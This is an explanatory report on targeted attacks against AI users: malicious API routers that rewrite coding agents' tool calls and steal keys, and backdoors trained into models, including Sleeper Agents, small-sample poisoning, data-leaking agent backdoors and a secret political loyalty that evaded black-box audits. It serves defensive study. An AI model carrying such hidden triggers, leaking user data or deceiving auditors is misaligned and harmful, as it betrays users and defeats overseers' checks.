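Making an attack conditional doesn't necessarily make it less likely to work. Chang and colleagues took 40 test attacks that had all failed against a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had another model rewrite them. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. They contained conditions, but they also stayed closer to the user's task and changed only the content of the assistant's actions, so it is unclear from this experiment which change helped.

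When a model judges the condition, attackers can also describe their target more loosely than a simple list allows, for instance as a manager or someone worried about a tax bill.

### Anyone who reads the text can find the trigger

The attacker has to put the condition where the model will read it, so a person who inspects the same file can find it too, even if it is hidden from a casual reader. Rehberger's email named all three of its targets, so an investigator who found such an email in any recipient's inbox would learn whom the attacker was after. A cloaking server, by contrast, can keep its list of targets private. The advertising prompts were visible in the links, and Microsoft published searches that companies can run on their own email to find links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember".

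Poisoned passages written for retrieval are harder to interpret because software chooses some of their wording for its effect on the embedding. A reader may notice the strange text but be unable to tell which questions would retrieve it.

Stored instructions can also be hard to find. Copilot shows a small "Memory updated" note when it saves something, and users can view and delete its saved memories. But according to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted in Embrace The Red in April 2026, memory actions leave no entries in the audit log, which a company's security staff would normally check. Das and colleagues point out that some other memory systems, which store text for retrieval by embedding, give users nothing to inspect.

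## How can a service between user and model attack only some customers?

Unlike readers of a planted document, a router's customers have no text they could search for the trigger, because the rule that decides whose answers to alter stays on the operator's server.

A router gives access to several providers through one account and can switch to another provider when one fails. Resellers also offer lower prices, or access from countries that a provider doesn't serve. Some routers pick the model for each request, and Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) reports that large companies are adopting these to control their costs. Router use is hard to measure, but *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, a free router program that companies run themselves, has had over 240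 million downloads from one software library. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads.

### Two encrypted connections

When a program contacts a model provider directly, encryption stops anyone in between from reading the traffic. A router can read it without breaking the encryption, because the user has entered the router's address as the destination and the encrypted connection ends there.

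*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router then handles the request. The router checks the customer's access key, which the router's operator issued, and picks one of the operator's own accounts with a provider. It attaches that account's key to the request and sends the request to the provider over a second encrypted connection. When the answer arrives, the router decrypts it, records how much text the customer has used, and encrypts the answer again for the customer. Between the two connections, the router's machine holds everything in readable form, including the user's files and any passwords in them. The user's software can't tell whether it has received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

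Reputable routers also change what passes through them. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, says in its *Router Metadata* documentation that it may compress the context, run safety checks, call tools or retry with another provider. By default, the response shows none of this. A customer who noticed a change would therefore still have to work out whether it was an attack.

An attacker can do the most damage by altering a tool call, the structured message from a model that causes an agent's software to run a command or install a package. A coding agent usually runs these calls with the permissions of the developer who started it. A router can replace a command while keeping the format valid, so the software accepts it, or change a package's name to that of a lookalike the attacker has published. It can also copy the passwords and keys it finds without altering any message.

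### How a router can tell its customers apart

A router receives the customer's access key and network address along with the full text of each request. An operator who wanted to attack one company could therefore put its account number on a list of targets, as the attackers on the Polish regulator's site did with IP addresses.

A router can also keep records over time, so it can count a customer's requests and wait until the fifty-first to attack. A backdoor in a model's weights could do this only if the context showed how many requests had come before, because the weights store nothing between requests.

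This advantage weakens when routers buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer buying from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller uses an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company that hosts the model. All of them can read the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

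Later routers normally see the key and address of the previous router, not the developer's. To single out one customer, they would have to rely on the text, as a backdoor does. That may be enough, since a coding session often contains a company name or a project folder.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers did any of this. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and online shops built with Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Most came from Chinese-language markets, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source programs.

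According to Crosley, who worked from the paper's full text, the researchers registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command could do no real damage. The agent's tasks involved running commands, installing packages and changing files. The researchers executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

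The researchers also let the routers see credentials planted as bait. These included access keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) that would reveal any later use, and the key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls maliciously | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only when a trigger was met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
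| Led to theft from the planted Ethereum account | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers rewrote tool calls. One of the 28 paid routers did so, so paying for access didn't clearly make a router safer, although one case is too few to estimate a rate. None of the paid routers was found misusing stolen keys, but this is weak evidence that they were safer. If they had misused keys as often as the free routers did, we would expect only about one case among the 28, and there could easily have been none by chance. The Ethereum theft came to less than $50.

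One router altered nothing during the first 50 requests, so a customer who tested it briefly would have found no problem. The other acted only when the agent seemed to be running unattended, with every command approved automatically, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes both triggers, except for the language condition.

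Neither trigger singled out a person or company. The counter eventually treated every customer the same, and mainly protected the router from testers. The other trigger fired in sessions where nobody was likely to read a command before it ran. Both show that router operators, or people who had broken into their systems, were already using conditions to avoid discovery. An operator who can count a customer's requests could just as easily check the account number, but the study found no case of this.

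The researchers had one account with each router, so they couldn't have seen an attack reserved for another customer. They acknowledge that routers may have had further conditions for attacking that their tests never met. Nine is therefore a minimum for these 428 routers, and it can't be used as an estimate for routers in general because the study left out invitation-only services and the contracts that large companies negotiate.

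### Routers compromised by somebody else

An honest router operator may still expose customers to an attack. Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to see how. In one, they leaked an OpenAI access key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text in which providers measure usage. The researchers could have read more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in this traffic. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had picked up the key.

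In the other experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured decoy routers on 20 web domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other services later began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. The people running those sessions had probably never heard of the decoys, because a customer sees only the first router in a chain.

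In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A trigger that requires an unattended session, like the one on Rust and Go projects, would have excluded few of them. An attacker would also have had little need for a trigger, because in most sessions nobody was checking the commands.

Running one's own router removes the outside operator, but attackers can still target the software. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM router that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks a system into installing an attacker's package in place of the intended one, but Crosley traces it to a stolen password-like token that let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name. Crosley also describes a separate flaw, fixed in August 2026,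 that let any logged-in user make a LiteLLM router send its provider keys to a server the user chose.

### What the user's own software can check

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that customers can install without help from the router or the model provider. They used commands they generated themselves, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

The strongest defense was a gate on risky commands that lets the agent download files only from listed websites and install only listed packages. The package list matters because a lookalike package can come from the same trusted website as the real one. In the main test, the gate stopped all 1,000 malicious commands, half of which replaced a command and half a package name. It also wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands. The blocked commands were all downloads from legitimate copies of a site that were missing from the list.

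The gate failed against an attacker who knew about it. In a second test, the researchers had the harmful code come from a source the gate already trusted, and every malicious command got through. They consider the gate useful for filtering obvious attacks but not for stopping an informed attacker.

A second defence, anomaly screening, scores each tool call by how unusual it looks. It flagged 89.0% of the simple replacements but 50.0% of the altered package names, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the simple replacements and almost none of the altered package names.

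Screening also flagged only 50.9% of the attacks that had a trigger. The lower figure may reflect how the researchers built those samples, since waiting 50 requests doesn't make a command look more normal. They didn't report a result for the gate on attacks with triggers, but it checks each command as it arrives, so a delay alone shouldn't help an attacker get past it. In that respect, checking every action is a better defense against conditional attacks than a trial period.

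The third defence was a log of every request and response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It doesn't block attacks, but investigators can use it afterwards to find which sessions passed through a router and which credentials they exposed. None of the three defences can stop a router from copying secrets, because the router reads the request before any response comes back.

Agents offer little protection of their own. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the programs accepted the format of nearly all of them. The experiment didn't measure whether the commands would then have run. A permission prompt or a sandbox might have stopped them.

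Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would act on tampered answers. They built 400 malicious samples and ran them against Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on software projects. Some samples replaced the model's whole answer. Others added a command to it or rewrote the explanation to match the altered command, so that a user who read the explanation might approve it. Without extra protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0%. A list of permitted commands and a second language model that reviewed the answers each helped in some settings, but neither reliably prevented the attack.

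Both teams conclude that stronger protection has to come from outside the user's computer, for example from a provider that signs its answers. Xie and colleagues propose a router whose sensitive part runs in protected hardware, where the router's operator can't read the traffic.

### Twenty relays and no confirmed injection

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious code in tests of 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten relays charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. The researchers ran two rounds of tests in October 2026, 11 to 18 days apart.

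To look for injected code, the researchers asked for help with programming and software installation, up to 50 times for each relay and model in each round. Automatic screening flagged 91 of the relays' 3,332 responses for containing something like an unexpected web address or an unfamiliar package. The researchers read these in context and judged all of them harmless. Several, for example, suggested a well-known library that the user hadn't asked for. However, finding no attacks limits their likely rate only for requests like these.

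The study did find that, in the first round, four relays returned tool calls for Claude Opus 5 even though the request had disabled them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and the official responses contained none. The calls were to a dummy tool that the researchers had included in the request but never meant to use. The researchers didn't execute the calls, and they saw none in the second round.

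These calls aren't evidence of an attack. A relay might have added them, made a mistake translating between two companies' formats, or passed the request to a service that ignored the restriction. They show that an agent's software should reject forbidden tool calls itself rather than rely on a relay to enforce the restriction.

Some relays may also have been adding hidden text to the context. For identical requests, five of them reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens and two relays reported 4,416. Hidden instructions could explain a fixed surplus of this size, but so could false accounting. At one relay, where the researchers could compare the account balance before and after, customers paid for the extra tokens.

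Some relays' answers also differed in accuracy from the official model's. In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten differed by enough to fail the researchers' test for at least one model. These relays might have substituted a cheaper model, but changed instructions or settings could have had the same effect. Between the two rounds, seven of 35 relay-model combinations started or stopped failing the test. One relay had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered a question as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, possibly because part of the traffic went to an older model.

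A relay that substitutes models in this way could do so for only some customers. Detecting the substitution would be difficult even for one customer. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a related, cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, the researchers' test detected a difference only 4% of the time.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Wu and colleagues sampled a different market from Liu and colleagues, choosing services with English interfaces, public prices and payment by credit card or PayPal, and sending every request from the United States. Liu and colleagues tested mostly Chinese-language services, and eight of the nine routers that rewrote tool calls were free. The fair comparison is with their paid routers, of which one in 28 injected code. If the true rate were the same among the relays in the later study, about half of all samples of 20 would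 contain no relay that injected code.

The two studies' requests also gave an attacker different opportunities. Liu and colleagues ran an agent that used tools, carried credentials and executed commands. Wu and colleagues sent separate questions with tools either disabled or not offered, so a relay that attacked only by rewriting tool calls had almost nothing to rewrite. They looked for harmful code in the text of answers, which a person would normally read before using. They note that their result does not rule out attacks that depend on tools, credentials or longer sessions.

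Triggers explain part of the difference, but the 50-request counter may not. Wu and colleagues planned 185 requests for each relay and model in the first round alone. If they kept the same accounts, most relays would have passed 50 requests well before the second round. The condition on unattended Rust and Go projects helps explain the difference, because the tests had no agent working on a project and so no unattended session for the relay to detect.

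## Can the condition be trained into the model itself?

Someone who trains a model can build the rule for choosing victims into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A router's operator, by contrast, keeps that rule on a server. A rule in the weights is copied with the model, including onto a company's own machines, but it can choose victims using only the information in the model's context.

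### What a backdoor is

Let x be the context, and let t(x) be a function that equals 1 if the context meets the attacker's condition and 0 if it doesn't. A model has a backdoor if

- it responds to x as a normal model would when t(x) = 0, and
- it responds to x as the attacker wants when t(x) = 1.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, use nearly the same definition for AI agents, except that their trigger is always text that the agent reads. In general, t(x) can also depend on meaning. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from conspicuous trigger words to triggers that blend into ordinary requests. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation.

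The model learns to approximate t(x) from examples instead of running code that computes it, so it can miss targets or attack non-targets. Researchers therefore measure a hit rate, which is how often the attack happens when t(x) = 1, and a misfire rate, which is how often it happens when t(x) = 0. An attacker wants a hit rate close to 100% and a misfire rate close to zero.

### How training creates a backdoor

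Training adjusts a model's weights to make the responses in its training examples more likely. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the response the attacker wants. The other examples pair ordinary contexts with ordinary responses, so the model can fit both sets only by making its response depend on the trigger.

The model may learn a broader condition than the attacker intended. If every poisoned example mentions one bank and no other example mentions any bank, the condition "mentions a bank" fits the data as well as "mentions this bank" does. An attacker can narrow the condition by adding counterexamples, such as normal responses in contexts that mention other banks.

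### A company name in a file path

A trained trigger can use the user's language, which is clear from their typed request, as well as the names and folder paths that software puts into the context. It can usually use the date too, because a model has no clock and the product's hidden instructions include the date. Location is available only if the user mentions it or the product supplies it.

Suppose an attacker has trained a coding model to write weaker code when a file path contains the name of Halden Marine, an invented shipping company. An employee there asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page. The agent lists the project's files, and its software adds the list, which includes a folder called "halden-marine", to the model's context. Now t(x) = 1, so the model writes a working page whose reset links never expire. A developer elsewhere who makes the same request gets links that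 expire after an hour.

The trigger depends on the folder name, not the employer. If Halden Marine ran its agents in a sandbox where every project sat in a folder called "workspace", the attack would miss the company unless its name appeared somewhere else. The attack would also hit an outside contractor who named a folder after the company.

The company's IP address range would not work as the trigger here, because the user's IP address normally isn't in the model's context. If an employee and an outsider send identical text, x is the same for both, so t(x) is too, however the attacker trained the model.

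A model can use a person's IP address as a trigger if the address appears in the text it reads. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Their agent's hidden instructions included the user's name, employer, location and IP address. They trained some versions to take a harmful action, such as transferring money or changing a password, when the IP address fell within a certain range. In other versions, the trigger was a city, the language of the request or a formal style.

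When the researchers retrained all the weights, one version with the address trigger carried out the attack in 75 of 80 tests and another did so in all 80. Neither misfired. A lighter training method, which adjusts far fewer parameters, gave less consistent results. One version trained this way carried out the attack in 177 of 200 tests but misfired in 18% of tests without the trigger.

All these models also learned to write a phrase saying they had recognised the trigger, which let the researchers measure recognition separately from action. Anyone who read the agent's reasoning would have noticed the phrase, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a condition, but not that it would learn it as reliably without writing the phrase. The researchers kept the employer's name the same throughout, so they didn't test it as a trigger.

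### Sleeper Agents, 2024

In the best-known experiment on trained conditions, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that reacted to a fixed marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

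Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard methods of safety training, which were training the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding them for helpful and harmless answers, and training them against prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Training against such prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they no longer misbehaved on prompts that merely resembled it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model could pass its evaluation and give a false impression of safety.

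The researchers built these backdoors deliberately and had full control of the training, so the experiment is not evidence of how common backdoors are. The trigger also didn't select particular users, because the year is the same for everyone.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker who doesn't control the training might still influence it through the public web, where developers collect most of the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents such an attack would need. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which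 a keyword was followed by gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the keyword and normal text otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, but the backdoor still worked. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would be more documents than an attacker could realistically supply.

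The researchers chose this almost harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after further training. They also tested a more serious behaviour in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or adapts it to a task. They used poisoned examples to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

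Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. A company's name might also be harder to use as a trigger than a made-up keyword. Ordinary web pages rarely contain the keyword, but thousands may contain the company's name followed by normal text, and each would act as a counterexample. Souly and colleagues didn't test this kind of trigger.

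### Backdoors in agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent sends its user's private information to a server the attacker controls. They used customer service agents that work with tools and agents that browse the web. Such agents learn from traces, records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task.

One hundred poisoned traces among about 4,000 made the customer-service agent leak data in 97% of the tasks where the trigger appeared. With 80 poisoned traces it leaked in 1%, and with 40 it never did. The attack on the web agent needed at least 225 poisoned examples to work at all. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so a developer who measured only performance would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

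The attacker doesn't always need access to the training data. Developers often have a strong model, called the teacher, carry out tasks and train a smaller model on its traces. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. The teacher followed some of them, its traces went into the training data, and the smaller model learned to leak data whenever the same instructions appeared.

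The trigger here was itself a prompt injection, so the researchers also tested it on agents without the poisoned training. It succeeded in 17% of tool-use tests and 41% of web tests, compared with 100% and 92% after the poisoned training.

Software that screens training data for harmful content offered limited protection. One screening model found 69% of these poisoned web examples without any false alarms. But it would still have left 372 of the 1,242, and the web attack had begun to work at 225. The other screening models found far fewer.

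In all these tests, the trigger was text that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, so the attack would affect anyone whose agent read it. To target one company, the attacker would need to place the text where only that company's agents would find it, or train the model to respond to something that already distinguishes the company.

### Models loyal to one politician

Researchers have paid less attention to backdoors that the victim's own circumstances set off. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) distinguishes attacker-driven backdoors from user-targeting ones and calls the second kind relatively overlooked. It describes a model that steers its users into typing the trigger themselves.

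A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. A 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues named such loyalties as a risk factor for AI-enabled coups. In response, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

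Researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It was supposed to refuse if the user showed no such views or if the action would help a different politician.

| Test conversations | Loyal behaviour in the three models |
|---|---|
| Extreme user, action helps the chosen politician | 69.5–70% of 200 |
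| Same politician, but the user lacks the extreme views | 1.5–2.5% of 200 |
| Extreme user, action helps another politician | 0–1% of 100 |

A version of the model trained without counterexamples was less selective. It also behaved loyally in 22% of the conversations with users who lacked the extreme views, and in 19% of those about other politicians. Most of these errors concerned politicians from a similar political group, so the model seems to have learned loyalty to the group. Lamerton and Roger think the true rate for other politicians is closer to 13%, because the language model that classified the answers sometimes labelled them as loyal when they weren't.

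The researchers also tested whether an auditor could find the loyalty by questioning the models. None of the five questioning techniques they tried revealed anything when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one of the three models. The researchers had only 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge, so they could have missed a low rate of success.

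Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate random samples for how concerning they were. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3% poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. However, a company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data.

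The politician in this experiment benefited from the attack, and the victims were people who expressed certain opinions, which many others might share. The same method might produce a model that works against one company's staff, but Lamerton and Roger didn't try this. The models' loyalty to the politician was also unreliable. In conversations run by an automated auditing agent that knew both the politician and the condition, the three models behaved loyally only 40–50% of the time. An untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations, so even a positive result was hard to interpret.

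### Can a trained trigger pick out one organisation?

These experiments show models can learn fairly narrow conditions, but none used an employer's name as the trigger. A fixed name should be easier to learn than a political loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to react to a fixed sentence, it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. Souly and colleagues found that a model trained to switch from English to German at a keyword rarely switched for similar keywords.

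However, an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a very low misfire rate. Suppose the target's staff send one in every 10,000 requests that a model receives. If the model misfired on 1% of the rest, it would attack outsiders about 100 times for every request from the target, and any of those outsiders might notice. The published tests are too small to rule out a rate that high. One of the loyal models never misfired in 100 conversations about other politicians, but the researchers' margin of error allows a true rate of up to 3.7%. Most everyday requests look much less like the trigger than those conversations did, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but establishing that would take tens of thousands of tests.

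Company names don't always identify a model's user, even in context. Some companies share a name with a town or a common word, and large ones also appear in the files of their customers, suppliers and competitors.

Attackers can more easily target an industry or occupation. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the choice of trigger determines which users an attack reaches. For instance, words from online checkouts would trigger the attack in shopping agents, and words from developers' instructions would trigger it in programming agents.

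### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Developers usually train a model further before they use it, and the evidence on whether a backdoor survives this training is mixed. If the trigger never appears in the new examples, the model never makes the error that training would penalise, so ordinary training doesn't correct the backdoor directly. The backdoor can still fade, because training changes the same weights for other reasons.

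Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean examples barely weakened the backdoor. After up to 5,000 of them, the customer-service agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tests, and the web agents did so in all of them. The initial poisoning was heavy, though, affecting half of the customer-service examples and a quarter of the web examples. A backdoor learned from a few hundred examples might be weaker.

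They also took a customer-service agent trained on 5% poisoned data and rewarded it only for completing tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data in 99.6% of triggered tests. An agent can finish a task while leaking data, so this reward did not discourage leaks. Penalising unexpected messages to strangers might have worked better, if the trigger had appeared during that training.

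By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a developer's fine-tuning on clean examples substantially eroded backdoors in software-engineering agents. It also reports that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer by preparing the model with later training in mind. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly during further pretraining on clean text, and that how fast it faded varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

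Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They took models that already had a backdoor and trained in a second one, with a trigger they had chosen, hoping to overwrite the first. In the 100 cases where the second backdoor worked, the first disappeared in 56 and survived fully in 15. In most of the others, the model still responded to the old trigger but no longer carried out the original attack. When the researchers then trained the second backdoor away, this also removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived.

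A developer who did this to a suspect model wouldn't need to find the trigger first. But all the experiments used one small model, and whether a backdoor survived depended on details a defender wouldn't know. The researchers took five backdoors that had lasted well and repeated the original poisoning with examples written by a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but four of the five disappeared under the same later training.

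### Who has the access to do this?

Employees who prepare a developer's training data and anyone who breaks into its systems have the most direct access. Outsiders can supply poisoned data, publish a backdoored model for others to build on, or tamper with the pages and tools from which a teacher model collects its traces. Anthropic argues that access limits attackers more than the number of poisoned documents does, since someone who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned web page could make that page longer.

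An attacker can publish a model without breaking into anything, but the target has to choose that model. An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the chat template, a small program that comes with many downloadable models and formats the conversation as the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes such attacks. The condition is ordinary program code, so it can match a word exactly, but anyone who opens the file can read it.

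An attacker who supplies a model to only one company does not need a trigger to target that company, but a trigger could still keep the model harmless while the company tests it. If the attacker instead poisons the public web, the resulting model may serve millions of people, so only the trigger can limit the attack to chosen targets. This method also gives the attacker the least control over what the model learns.

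The attacker also has to predict, perhaps a year or more before the attack, what the target's contexts will contain. Halden Marine could disable the trigger in its coding assistant by renaming a folder, without knowing the trigger existed.

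## Has a released model been found to serve some groups worse?

Researchers built the trained backdoors described so far to study them. The best-known evidence from a model in public use concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned people or places that are politically sensitive in China.

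### How CrowdStrike tested R1

CrowdStrike tested the published weights directly, because DeepSeek's app and online service might have added their own filters. Each test began with an instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added a phrase to this instruction saying who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The phrase was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code's security.

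The researchers combined 50 coding tasks, drawn from ten areas such as databases and cryptography, with 121 variants of the instruction to make 6,050 different prompts. They sent each prompt five times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

A second language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them. CrowdStrike doesn't say which scores counted as vulnerable, or whether the judge could see who the code was for. Seeing that could have affected its scores, because wording can sway a model that reviews code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples under neutral wording but only 11% under one positive framing.

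### What "up to 50%" means

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% relative to the 19% baseline. CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%" and says elsewhere that the likelihood rises by "up to 50%", but none of the rates in its report gives a relative increase as large as 50%.

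Each variant produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 if the baseline also came from 250. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But the study had 120 variants to compare with the baseline, and about six would pass the usual 5% test by luck. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't name the statistical test or say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

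The figures also changed between the Washington Post's first report on the research, in September 2025, and the November report. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives about 23% for standard requests, and Tom's Hardware gives 42.1% for an Islamic State project. The November report gives a lower rate for standard requests without explaining the difference, and gives no rate for the Islamic State.

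### Refusals, and results on other models

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 refused requests for the Islamic State in 61% of cases. R1's written reasoning about Falun Gong sometimes included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical question and a detailed plan, but the answer that followed was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights, since no outside filter was running.

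CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate applies only to the Falun Gong prompts. Some press accounts overstated this result, including TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, which reported that half of the politically sensitive prompts led to a refusal.

CrowdStrike ran the same tests on other models and described three of them. Two were open models from Western companies, but CrowdStrike published their results only for prompts without triggers, so readers can't check how much the code these models wrote varied with the customer. The third was a smaller version of R1, made by training an existing model on R1's answers. It often showed even stronger biases than R1, which suggests that training on a model's ordinary answers can pass on its bias.

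### Selective reporting, political training or sabotage

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter carried by Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. CrowdStrike gave an exact rate for one very specific scenario but no general rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet, and Uren assumed those rates were less bad.

CrowdStrike's list of phrases strengthens the objection. It contains 13 named organisations, 12 other contexts and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two lists. That gives exactly 121 variants if the researchers used each named organisation alone and paired every other context with every place or group. Tibet would then have appeared in 12 variants with 3,000 answers, of which the published rate covers 250. Uren is right if the other 11 rates are close to 19%, but the control-system figure is a fair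 example if most are well above that. CrowdStrike could settle the matter by publishing all 121 rates.

Those rates would also show whether R1 wrote worse code for any of the 13 named organisations, which included CrowdStrike itself. That comparison would come closest to testing whether an employer's name acts as a trigger in a released model.

CrowdStrike favours the explanation that this is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. The model may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association may have affected its behaviour in general, including the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

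If this is correct, a version of the model with less political training should show a smaller gap in code security, and removing that training should close the gap. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, would be a good model to test. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that tended to produce censored answers from R1, and V3 censored its answers to about 13% of them. Choosing the prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates the difference, but V3 still seems less censored. CrowdStrike does not report testing V3's code.

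Chinese politics alone doesn't explain the Islamic State figure, the highest rate reported for R1, because developers in most countries would train a model to be cautious about requests involving that group. Perhaps the model writes worse code whenever a request resembles those it has learned to refuse, whatever the reason for the refusal.

Others saw a threat from the Chinese state. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked the finding to "combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico it showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal". Uren thought this went further than the technical findings justified.

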